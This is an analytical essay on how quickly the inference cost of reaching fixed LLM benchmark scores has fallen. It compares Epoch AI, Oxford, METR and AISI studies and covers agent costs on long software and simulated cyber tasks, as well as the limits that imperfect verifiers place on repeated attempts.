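To track the price of a fixed score, a researcher picks a benchmark score and lists every model that reaches it, with its release date and price. The researcher then goes through the list in date order and keeps only the models that are cheaper than every earlier one. A line fitted to the logarithms of the remaining prices gives the factor by which the price changes each year.

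*LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Cottier, Snodin and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2025) tracks the price of reaching a fixed score on six benchmarks. One of its series starts with GPT-4, which scored 33% on GPQA Diamond.

| Date | Model | Score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
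| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

Claude 3 Opus also beat 33% in March 2024, but it cost $30 per million tokens, so it has no place in the series.

The price fell about 310-fold in 21 months, or 26-fold a year. Cottier and colleagues give a higher figure, 40-fold a year, because they fitted a line through all six points. The line starts at $53, above GPT-4's actual price, and ends at $0.08, below Phi 4's.

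Cottier and colleagues found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The 900 seems to come from the price of matching GPT-4o's 53% on GPQA Diamond, which fell from $7.50 to $0.12 between May and December 2024. That is a factor of about 60 in seven months, and the annual figure assumes the same pace for another five. Cottier and colleagues cautioned that the fastest falls were all recent and might not persist.

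METR points out that the cost of reaching a score is finite only for a model that can reach it. A score that no cheaper model has matched therefore yields no rate of price decline and can't be included in a series, just as a table of successes omits unmatched runs. Every series in Cottier's data has at least four models.

### Pricing the task instead of the token

Price-per-token series became less reliable once reasoning models, which write long chains of thought, entered the market in late 2024. If a new model costs half as much per token but writes ten times as many tokens, the series shows the price halving while the buyer's bill rises fivefold.

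Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues avoided the problem in *The Price of Progress* (November 2025, revised March 2026) by pricing whole benchmark runs. They multiplied token counts from Epoch AI's benchmark results by the lowest price any provider charged. The prices came from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, and covered April 2024 to November 2025.

They kept only the best buys, meaning models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. They then fitted the equation

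log(cost) = a + b × log-odds(score) + c × time.

The coefficient c is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of the price at a constant score, so the price falls by a factor of e^(−c) each year.

| Benchmark | Annual price factor | 90% interval | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| AIME (practice version) | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32 | 13 |

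Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a five- to tenfold fall each year. For software repair, though, the interval includes values below 1, which would mean that prices rose. Their data are therefore consistent with no progress on SWE-bench Verified.

Two of their choices probably push the rates up. They counted each price cut as a new observation but left out price increases, which they thought mostly happened when cheap providers stopped serving old models. They also focused on the models that offered the best value. With every model included, the factors fall to 3.8 for GPQA Diamond, 7.0 for AIME and 1.6 for SWE-bench Verified.

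To separate technical progress from competition, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the analysis on open models. Anyone can run these, so a seller can't charge much more than the cost of the computation. The best-value open models became 4.6 to 4.7 times cheaper each year. After removing a 30% annual fall in the cost of chips, they attributed a factor of about 3 to better algorithms.

On AIME, the factor for open models is less than half the 11.7 for all models, so shrinking profit margins may explain much of the difference. Margins cannot shrink forever, so a long-term forecast should not assume that this part of the price decline will continue.

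Luke Emberson and David Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), a later Epoch AI study, comes closest to measuring the price decline that the preview argument depends on. It estimated that the cost of reaching a given score had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. According to Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), the study used the cheapest way to reach each score across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. An old model at its most expensive setting can therefore appear in the same series as a new model at its cheapest.

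The five benchmarks covered mathematics, science and games of skill. According to Roodman and Bye's summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), the price fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics problems. The summary extends the 13-fold rate back to November 2021, but the evidence for the first years is coarser. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that Epoch AI tracked costs only from 2023 and extrapolated the earlier ones.

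In the summary's main example, o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents a question, and GPT-5.6 Luna later matched that score for 0.04 cents. The price fell 725-fold in just under 18 months, or more than 80-fold a year. Roodman and Bye date the starting point to 31 January 2025, the release date of o3-mini. OpenAI released o3 itself in April, so if Roodman and Bye did mean o3, the price fell even faster.

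The 75% is probably a score corrected for guessing. Tom's Hardware gives the threshold as 81.25%, which is three-quarters of the way from random guessing to a perfect score on a test with four options per question. If so, o1's single-attempt score of 77.3% would have fallen short.

### Newly reached scores get cheaper fastest

The price of a fixed score falls much faster for some scores than for others, which an average such as 13-fold a year doesn't show. When Gundlach and colleagues divided models into bands by their GPQA Diamond score, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

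Emberson and Roodman found a similar pattern over time. The price of achieving a given score falls by 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) when a model first reaches it, but by 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. The slowdown was pronounced on only three of the five benchmarks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*.

A costly run usually reaches a score that no ordinary model has reached, so the fast early rate of price decline seems the right one for a forecast if its causes would also make such runs cheaper. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to offer a new level of performance can briefly charge a premium, until competitors catch up. Competition over margins would do little to make a costly run cheaper, because the run is expensive mainly for the number of tokens it uses. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of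 stronger models may make greater use of distillation and of designs that run only part of the model for each token. These techniques would reduce the cost of such a run more than competition would.

The AIME data include one direct test with a premium of 10. A model that cost $0.10 to run scored about as well as one that had cost $1.00 three months earlier. At the average rate of price decline for AIME, that drop should have taken 11 months.

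### Pricing the whole market

A price series built from the cheapest models includes only a small part of what is on sale. Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, built something closer to an inflation index, which tracks the price of AI across the market at constant quality. It uses 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models and a capability scale that Zhu fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores. The main estimate covers January 2025 to July 2026.

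The simplest index, which follows each model's own price from month to month, shows prices falling only 7% a year. It misses improvements in quality, because companies rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price.

Zhu therefore used a *hedonic index*, a standard method for computers and other products that improve quickly. It estimates how much more buyers pay for a more capable model, then subtracts the value of the improvement from the change in price:

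change in index = change in average log price − (log price per unit of capability × change in average capability).

The average log price rose by 0.07 a year, but the improvement in capability alone would have raised it by 0.58 a year. The quality-adjusted log price therefore fell by 0.51 a year, which is a price drop of about 40% (95% interval 10% to 59%). At that rate, the price falls by a factor of only 1.67 each year.

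The index fell in steps as new models entered the market. Half of the fall occurred in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the data, and September 2025, when GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano did. From January to July 2026, the log of the index rose by an estimated 0.05, with an interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28.

An index with so few large steps is sensitive to how it treats individual months. The first version of Zhu's study included August 2026 and reported a fall of 0.73 a year, or 52%. But August prices came from live web pages instead of archived ones, and the median price change was zero for models that appeared in both July and August. Zhu concluded that the apparent drop reflected the change of source and ended the main estimate in July.

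### Why the estimates differ

Part of the gap between 1.67-fold and 13-fold comes from the choice of models. Zhu's index weights all offers equally, including those that few people may buy, while Roodman's series follows the best deal. But Zhu also found that the lowest price per token among models above the median capability of January 2025 fell by a factor of only 1.6 a year, or 2.3 among models above the 75th percentile. Following the cheapest model is therefore not enough to produce a rate like 13.

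Restricting the index to models with usage records makes a bigger difference. Zhu had 2025 records for 56 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. At constant capability, their prices fell sevenfold a year, or 22-fold when weighted by usage. This check covers one marketplace, one year and a simpler version of the index, so it doesn't establish the rate for the whole market. It suggests, however, that people who choose their models carefully have seen prices fall much faster than the average list price implies.

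An older OECD index also covered a broad market, including models for images and other media as well as text. Zhu reports that it fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or a factor of about 2.4 a year.

The disagreement over whether to measure price per token or per task is harder to resolve, because the bias has probably changed direction. Gundlach and colleagues argue that price per token exaggerated the fall in earlier data, because reasoning models used many more tokens than the models they replaced. More recently, some models, such as GPT-5.2 in Epoch AI's FrontierMath comparison, have cost more per token but needed fewer tokens for the same score, so an index of token prices would miss the saving from using fewer tokens.

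Zhu also tried to price completed tasks, but could not tell whether their quality-adjusted price had risen or fallen. The logarithm of the index rose by 0.79 a year in one version and fell by 0.48 in another, and every interval included zero. Artificial Analysis had measured each model's token use only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply that count to earlier months. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Emberson and Roodman's study. Zhu therefore says this index cannot be used to test their 13-fold rate.

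*What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy CatalystNeuro, uses Artificial Analysis's cost per task. It reports that a given level of performance cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier, and that the cost was falling faster over time. Both this and Zhu's flat token prices for 2026 could be correct if newer models need far fewer tokens per task. The monthly measurements of token use that Zhu recommends would show whether they do.

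The studies also cover different periods. Cottier's data go back to GPT-3, when few companies sold language models, while Gundlach and colleagues deliberately left out the market's first years. Zhu's main estimate starts in January 2025, and starting one month later lowers the estimated annual fall in log price from 0.51 to 0.43.

### Leaked benchmark questions

Memorised answers, which OpenAI found when it audited SWE-bench Verified, can also distort a price series. A cheap new model trained on the benchmark's questions may lower the price of a fixed score without having the ability the score is supposed to measure.

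Even a small leak of test questions into training data can greatly distort the measured fall in price. Where scores rise as slowly with spending as o3's did on ARC-AGI-1, 5 points gained from memorized answers would look like a tenfold fall in price. Leaks distort the trend mainly when newer models gain more from them than older ones did. If every model gained the same 5 points, most of the error would cancel out.

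Zhu looked for this problem in the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on the capability scale, testing whether models with equal overall capability but different release years scored differently on each benchmark. Nine of the benchmarks allowed the test, and six of those showed a difference. Leaks would produce this pattern, but models from different years also differ in other ways, so the result is not proof of leaks.

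Zhu then rebuilt the scale without those six benchmarks. The order of the models barely changed (rank correlation 0.998), but the measured price decline was slower. Zhu also compared three ways to handle errors in the capability estimates.

| Treatment of errors in capability | Annual fall with all ten benchmarks | Annual fall without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Draw many plausible values (chosen in advance) | 40% | 29% |
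| Shrink uncertain estimates towards the average | 53% | 30% |
| Treat the estimates as exact | 59% | 32% |

The slowdown could be due to chance under the treatment Zhu chose in advance, but it is too large for that under the other two.

The price trend could change while the ranking stayed the same because the index also depends on the distances between models. When Zhu treated the capability estimates as exact and used all ten benchmarks, a model one standard deviation more capable than another cost about 2.7 times as much. Without six of them, it cost 1.6 times as much. Average capability rose by about one standard deviation a year on both scales, so each year's improvement was worth less without the six benchmarks, and the quality-adjusted price fell more slowly.

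This correction doesn't apply to the 13-fold estimate, which depends on whether models reach a score, not on how much buyers pay for capability. According to Hindustan Times, Emberson and Roodman acknowledge that developers may optimise for popular benchmarks, which they call "benchmark-maxxing". A more direct test would price old and new models on questions written after all of them had finished training. If the price fell as fast on the new questions as on the old ones, leaked questions could not explain much of the trend.

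### What the rates imply for lead times

The table below shows the lead time that the formula gives for each rate. The calculation for Emberson and Roodman's slowing rate assumes that the price decline slows steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold a year over two years and then stays at 4.7-fold.

| Estimate | Annual price factor | Years for a premium of 10 | Premium of 100 | Premium of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
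| Cottier and colleagues, slowest series, per token | 9 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Cottier and colleagues, GPT-4's science score, per token | 40 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Cottier and colleagues, fastest series, per token | 900 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, best buys | 5 to 10 | 1.0–1.4 | 2.0–2.9 | 3.0–4.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, highest score band | 31 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, lowest score band | 1.7 | 4.3 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
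| Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms alone | 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Emberson and Roodman, average | 13 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Emberson and Roodman, slowing rate | 75 falling to 4.7 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| CatalystNeuro, past year | 30 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Zhu, whole market, per token | 1.67 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 13.5 |

A premium disappears within two years only if the price falls each year by a factor of at least the square root of the premium. That factor is about 3 for a premium of 10, 10 for a premium of 100 and 32 for a premium of 1,000. Most of the studies therefore support "one to two years" or less for a premium of 10. For a premium of 100, the claim holds only at a rate at or above the top of Gundlach's range, and for 1,000 only at one of the fastest rates in the table.

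For small premiums, the wait is shorter under the slowing rate than under the 13-fold average, because most of the fall in price comes early. For a premium of 1,000, the wait is the same under both.

Zhu's rate gives much longer waits, but it is a poor guide to expensive runs because it applies only if the later model uses as many tokens as the run did. Using fewer tokens is one of the main ways such results become cheap. The OpenRouter subset suggests the rate is also too slow for the models people use most.

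The estimated time for prices to fall remains wide even when the rate is based on whole tasks. Gundlach and colleagues' 90% interval for GPQA Diamond implies that a 100-fold fall would take between 1.9 and 5.1 years. Individual runs can fall outside any of these ranges, as o1's 1,000-sample AIME score did.

### Record scores are getting more expensive

While the price of a given score falls, the cost of setting a new record has risen. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best-scoring model on a benchmark rose between 3- and 18-fold a year. The two trends are compatible. In their example, prices fall tenfold but the next improvement needs 100 times more inference, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. The range is rough because it rests on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark.

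Higher spending also accounts for some of the progress in scores. When Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant, the scores of the best-value models rose about half as fast on GPQA Diamond. Holding cost constant made much less difference on AIME and SWE-bench Verified.

Rising record costs lengthen the lead time of each new record. If record runs become g times more expensive each year, prices fall by a factor of f each year, and users will pay the same amount as before, the lead time grows by ln(g) / ln(f) years each year. If prices fall 13-fold a year, a threefold annual rise in record costs adds about five months to the lead time each year. An 18-fold rise adds almost 14 months, so each year's record would become affordable more than two years after the previous one.

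Some newer models still cost more to use than their predecessors in 2026. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.69 per task, compared with $3.14 for Fable 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026). Longer, more expensive answers raised the cost even though Anthropic had cut one of its prices by 75%.

A shortage of computing power could also slow the fall in prices. In May 2026, Emberson and Sevilla estimated in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. A shortage might explain why Zhu's index was flat for the first seven months of 2026, but Zhu did not test for one. However, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their token prices within six weeks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, and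 CatalystNeuro found that the fall in cost per task was still accelerating in August.

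## The cost of long tasks done by AI agents

Most of the price studies cover exam questions and puzzles. Software and research tasks, by contrast, can take a person hours or days. The cost of using an agent for them can naturally be compared with the wage of the person who would otherwise do the work.

METR defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. In May 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

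### Ord's cost per human hour

Time horizons have grown exponentially for years, but METR's headline figures don't include what the agents spent. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord asked whether that spending had grown even faster. He could not use METR's total costs to find out, because METR lets each model keep working until its performance stops improving, and sometimes long after, so the total can be many times what the result needed. He instead used a chart from METR's GPT-5 evaluation that shows the time horizon each model reached at each level of spending.

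He divided the cost of a task at a model's horizon by the time a person would take to do it. If a task takes a person three hours and an agent does it for $30, the agent costs $10 per human hour, even if it finishes in ten minutes. On METR's chart, a human software engineer costs about $120 an hour.

An agent's cost per human hour first falls as tasks get longer, then rises. Ord calls the lowest point the "sweet spot". The cost there ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. Near the longest tasks a model can manage, the cost per human hour is often 10 to 100 times higher than at its sweet spot. Grok 4's hourly cost had risen to $13 by the time its horizon stopped growing.

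| Agent | Task length | Cost per human hour | Bill for one attempt | Share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 | $10 | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 | $240 | 100% |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 | 292% |

GPT-5 costs about 25 times as much to run on a task less than three times as long. A model also fails half its attempts at tasks as long as its horizon. If the user can recognise a failure and try again, a success costs twice as much as an attempt on average, so GPT-5 would cost $480 for a two-hour task that a person would do for $240.

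Models on the chart with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that METR's trend depends partly on unsustainable growth in spending. He expected real use of agents to fall further and further behind the record horizons.

Ord's data are thin, as he acknowledged. He had few models and did not plot their hourly costs against release dates, so he showed a correlation across models rather than a trend over time. The prices for OpenAI's models seemed to be estimates based on o1, and he thought the true costs might be several times lower. Because o3 and GPT-5 had long horizons as well as high estimated prices, overestimating their prices would create some of the correlation. It probably would not create all of it, because Ord saw a similar pattern in a later METR chart that uses tokens instead of dollars.

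### Longer tasks and more spending per hour

In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (Redwood Research, February 2026), Ryan Greenblatt argued that an agent's bill can rise for two reasons. The agent may be doing a bigger task, which would also cost more to give to a person, or it may be spending more relative to a person on a task of the same size. Only the second brings AI closer to being too expensive to use.

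Suppose a person costs $120 an hour and an old agent can do a one-hour task for $6. Each of two new agents can do an eight-hour task.

| Agent | Task length | Bill | Cost per human hour | Share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1 hour | $6 | $6 | 5% |
| New, agent A | 8 hours | $48 | $6 | 5% |
| New, agent B | 8 hours | $480 | $60 | 50% |

Agent A's bill is eight times the old one only because the task is eight times as long. Its developer could make the same improvement again, reach 64-hour tasks and still charge 5% of a person's wage. Agent B's bill is 80 times the old one, because the task is eight times as long and the hourly cost is ten times as high. Another such improvement would raise the cost to $600 per human hour, five times the wage.

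Agent A's result is already cheap when it appears, so only agent B's result fits the preview argument. Agent B's result costs ten times as much per hour as the old agent's work. If prices fall five- to tenfold a year, that premium would last 1.0 to 1.4 years.

Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was like agent A's. He thought the gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad was probably an exception, because some of the advances behind it let models make good use of far more compute relative to human cost. He also expected that, on tasks with easily checked answers, agents could work beyond the cheap range, but less efficiently. For example, if doubling the horizon took eight times the compute, each doubling would quadruple the agent's cost per hour of equivalent human work. The curves in his essay illustrate these ideas with invented data, so they are not evidence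 for them.

For each of 211 METR software tasks and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks, AISI found the fewest tokens that any agent had needed. That number grew with the time a human would take, raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If the power is 1, a task ten times as long needs ten times the tokens, so the tokens per human hour stay the same. At 0.7, the longer task needs only about five times the tokens, which halves the tokens per human hour. Either result would fit Greenblatt's view that longer tasks simply take more work.

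However, AISI looked at the cheapest success on each task, which may come from a different model each time and is weak evidence of what the best model usually costs to run. AISI's rough figures also don't fit its own estimate well. They are thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute and millions for one that takes an hour. Taken literally, these figures mean that a task 60 times as long needs about 1,000 times as many tokens, which would support Ord.

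### Whether record horizons were affordable

In 2026, Anders Cairns Woodruff tested affordability directly by capping spending at levels from 1/4 down to 1/32 of the human cost. He found that models working at their 50% horizon cost about 3% as much as human labour, or $3.60 per human hour at Ord's human wage. Even the tightest cap, 1/32 (3.1%), would therefore allow a task of typical cost.

This 3% is far below the 100% and 292% Ord gives for GPT-5 and o3, but the two analyses conflict less than it seems. Ord's highest figures come from the ends of the curves, where each extra minute of horizon costs the most, and from the models whose prices he doubted. At their sweet spots, the models on his chart cost between 0.3% and 33% of the human wage, a range that easily includes 3%.

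How much a record horizon can preview depends on which of the two estimates is used. If companies adopt agents widely once the agents cost a tenth of a person's wage, or $12 per human hour, and prices fall five- to tenfold a year, the lead-time formula gives these waits.

| Estimate | Cost per human hour | Premium over $12 | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodruff, models at their horizon | $3.60 | Below 1 | None |
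| Ord, GPT-5 on 45-minute tasks | $13 | 1.1 | Under a month |
| Ord, GPT-5 on 2-hour tasks | $120 | 10 | 1.0–1.4 years |
| Ord, o3 on 1.5-hour tasks | $350 | 29 | 1.5–2.1 years |

If Woodruff is right, recent record horizons were affordable from the start, so they were not much of a preview of what would later become cheap. Someone forecasting the use of agents from METR's trend would not need to add a delay for cost. Much more expensive runs would also be possible, since an agent at 3% of the human wage could spend about 30 times as much before it cost as much as a person. The extra spending might not lengthen the horizon, however, because all the agents on Ord's chart eventually stopped gaining much from it.

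If Ord is right, the record time horizons of 2025 were one to two years ahead of ordinary use, which is the delay described in the preview argument. The delay would grow as the hourly cost of each new record rose.

Denain pointed out in a piece for Epoch AI that Ord compared only models that were the best available at release. That comparison can show that new records are getting more expensive, but not how quickly it gets cheaper to match an old one. Ord's own figures give a hint of how quickly. In April 2025, o3 needed $525 for a task of an hour and a half, and in August GPT-5 could do a two-hour task for $240, less than half as much. If METR overestimated both models' prices by the same factor, the comparison still holds.

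### Cheap attempts and cheap results

An agent that is cheap per attempt can still be an expensive way to complete a long task. *Agent economics*, a rough model on the Effective Altruism Forum that its author later revised, combines inference prices with Ord's idea that an agent's reliability has a half-life. On this assumption, an agent that completes half of all two-hour tasks completes a quarter of four-hour tasks and a sixteenth of eight-hour tasks. The cost of a success therefore grows exponentially with the length of the task, while the cost of paying a person grows only in proportion to it.

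If an agent has a two-hour horizon and costs Woodruff's $3.60 per human hour, one attempt at an eight-hour task costs about $29. A success takes 16 attempts on average and costs about $460, compared with $960 for a person. At 12 hours, the agent costs about $2,800 per success and the person $1,440. The two cost the same at about 10 hours. A tenfold price cut would move that point only to about 17 hours, while doubling the horizon at the old price would move it to about 20.

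If failures do accumulate this way, falling prices alone will not make long tasks practical, and the later model will also have to be more reliable. The calculation also assumes that identifying the successful attempt costs nothing.

A contributor to *The Scaling Sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* questioned a different assumption, that a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much. If longer tasks are worth more per hour, users might accept rising hourly costs. But if a person could do the same job for $120 an hour, few users would pay an agent much more than that unless they needed the work done faster than a person could manage.

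### Token budgets on simulated cyber tasks

AISI's 2026 cybersecurity tests show how results change when agents get larger token budgets. One test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps of a simulation with up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps with the same limit and was still making progress when it reached it. It was also the first model to finish the whole simulation, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The later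 version of Mythos Preview also finished a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version had never finished it.

The networks in these tests had no active defenders, so the scores do not show how the models would do against a well-defended target.

These runs used many tokens but cost little. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of about $80 per attempt for earlier tests with The Last Ones. For a 20-hour task, that is $4 per human hour, or about 3% of Ord's human wage, which is close to Woodruff's figure. If Mythos Preview's attempts also cost $80, each full success by its first version cost about $270, or $13 per human hour. The true figure may be higher because newer models can cost more per token.

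AISI also tested agents on shorter, self-contained cyber tasks. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) reports that the agents solved about 8% of these tasks only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. An attempt at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

For these tasks, AISI measures the horizon at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. One recent model's horizon was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about four hours with 50 million. For the best models as a group, the estimate rose from about two hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the set takes 12 hours.

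These numbers allow a rough check on how far in advance a large budget previews later capabilities. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon at 2.5 million tokens was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the sixfold rise from 40 minutes to four hours would take 12 months with no increase in budget. The lead-time formula gives 1.3 to 1.9 years for a 20-fold premium. Both estimates are close to the preview argument's one to two years.

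The newest models then beat the trend. With only 2.5 million tokens, the later version of Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six of AISI's longest tasks, which take people eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six.

### What a large budget on an old model misses

Running an old model with a large budget is a good preview only if new models mainly do the same things with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues' data can test this. They compared the oldest and newest models in each test, which came out 10 to 12 months apart. They estimated the change in the share of tasks a model could solve at least twice, with budgets of 5 million to 50 million tokens per attempt, and the change in the number of output tokens it used on the tasks it could solve.

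| Benchmark | Change in share of tasks solved | Change in tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's shorter cyber tasks | up 49 points | 4.0 times fewer |
| FrontierMath (12 problems) | up 63 points | 1.5 times fewer, could be chance |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up 25 points | 1.5 times fewer |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | up 19 points | 1.1 times more, could be chance |
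| HealthBench | up 10 points | 2.0 times fewer |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up 4 points | 1.2 times fewer |

Except on the cyber tasks, the newest models needed at least half as many tokens as the oldest for the tasks they could solve, so using fewer tokens would not alone bring the five- to tenfold yearly fall in cost that the price studies found. On most benchmarks, the models changed more in which tasks they could solve at all. Even with 50 million tokens per attempt, the oldest models failed many cyber tasks that the newest ones solved.

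An expensive run on an old model tends to understate what later models can do. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, never finished The Last Ones, even with 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview finished it two months later with the same budget. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had stopped improving before it reached the limit, so a larger budget would probably have revealed little more.

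AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on about 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set. So a buyer who needs a particular task done can't assume that next year's cheaper model will do it just because this year's expensive run did.

Spending on agents is also shifting away from many separate attempts, which are the easiest kind of spending to turn into a cheap single attempt. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally gained less from splitting a budget among ten separate attempts. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did slightly worse with ten attempts than with one long one. The training experiments with small open models did not cover such long sessions.

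### How evaluators use large budgets

AISI still uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens for its trend so that it can compare models from different years. Without the limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. But the limit also understates progress. For models released over the past year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

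To see what may later become cheap, AISI runs models at several budgets and plots success against tokens. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. If it has flattened, spending more on the same method would add little. AISI expects that results too expensive for most people now may become more accessible as the price per token falls. In his 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposed replacing single scores with such curves. He also wanted companies to account for realistic high-compute use in their preparedness frameworks, the rules that set which dangerous capabilities require extra safeguards.

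The curves can also show when a capability becomes affordable. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI, divides the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success is high at small budgets because almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. Starting a price forecast from the lowest point avoids counting tokens that didn't help.

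Testing every model this way is expensive because each task needs several long attempts. AISI is therefore trying to find the smallest budget that still shows what a model can do, and to predict high-budget results from cheaper runs. Such predictions could be hard, because on The Last Ones no run that stopped before 30 million tokens would have fully succeeded.

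## Evidence from tasks that no program can check

Almost all the evidence so far comes from tasks that a program can check, but much paid work can't be checked this way. An expert can mark a report, a legal draft or a proof written in prose, but this takes time, and two experts may give different marks. People can judge a business strategy, a novel or the choice of a research question only by taste or by waiting to see how it turns out.

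The preview argument applies to tasks that no program can check only if spending more on inference improves the results and a cheap model can later match them.

### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

Rerunning a model until an answer passes relies on the verifier to reject wrong answers. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied what happens when the verifier accepts some of them. They took programs that had passed the tests in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and ran much more thorough tests on them. Some failed, and programs by weaker models failed more often. The models are old (GPT-4o was the strongest), but the reasoning does not depend on which models were tested.

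Suppose a model gets a task right with probability r on each attempt, and the verifier accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones. With unlimited attempts, the probability that the accepted answer is right is

r / (r + (1 − r) × f).

A perfect verifier never accepts a wrong answer (f = 0), so the answer it accepts is always right for any task the model can ever solve. If the verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers (f = 1%), the accepted answer is right 92% of the time for a task that the model solves once in 10 attempts, 50% for once in 100 and 9% for once in 1,000. People pay for costly runs to solve tasks like the last two, and on those even a very good verifier leaves them with a wrong answer about half the time or more.

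Stroebl and colleagues' measurements for Llama 3.1 8B show how soon the gain runs out. They classed 58% of the exercises as easy, with a success rate of 87% per attempt, and 42% as hard, with a success rate of 13%. A quarter of the wrong programs passed the tests. These values give the following results as the number of attempts rises.

| Attempts allowed | Right program accepted | Wrong program accepted | Nothing accepted | Right minus wrong |
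|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% | 44.9 |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% | 47.2 |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% | 46.1 |
| 10 | 71.4% | 28.0% | 0.6% | 43.4 |
| Unlimited | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% | 43.2 |

Unlimited attempts would solve only 72% of the exercises here, whereas with perfect tests they would eventually solve all of them. The last column peaks at two attempts, assuming that a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good. The model solves most easy exercises on the first attempt, so further attempts go mainly to hard ones, where a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong than right. When Stroebl and colleagues counted the harm as four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared.

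A stronger model can get past this limit. GPT-4o solved more exercises in one attempt than several weaker models could have solved with unlimited attempts. A forecaster who relies on a costly run with a poor verifier may therefore underestimate what a later model will do, and can learn little from the run's price about when that model will arrive.

### Longer reasoning without a verifier

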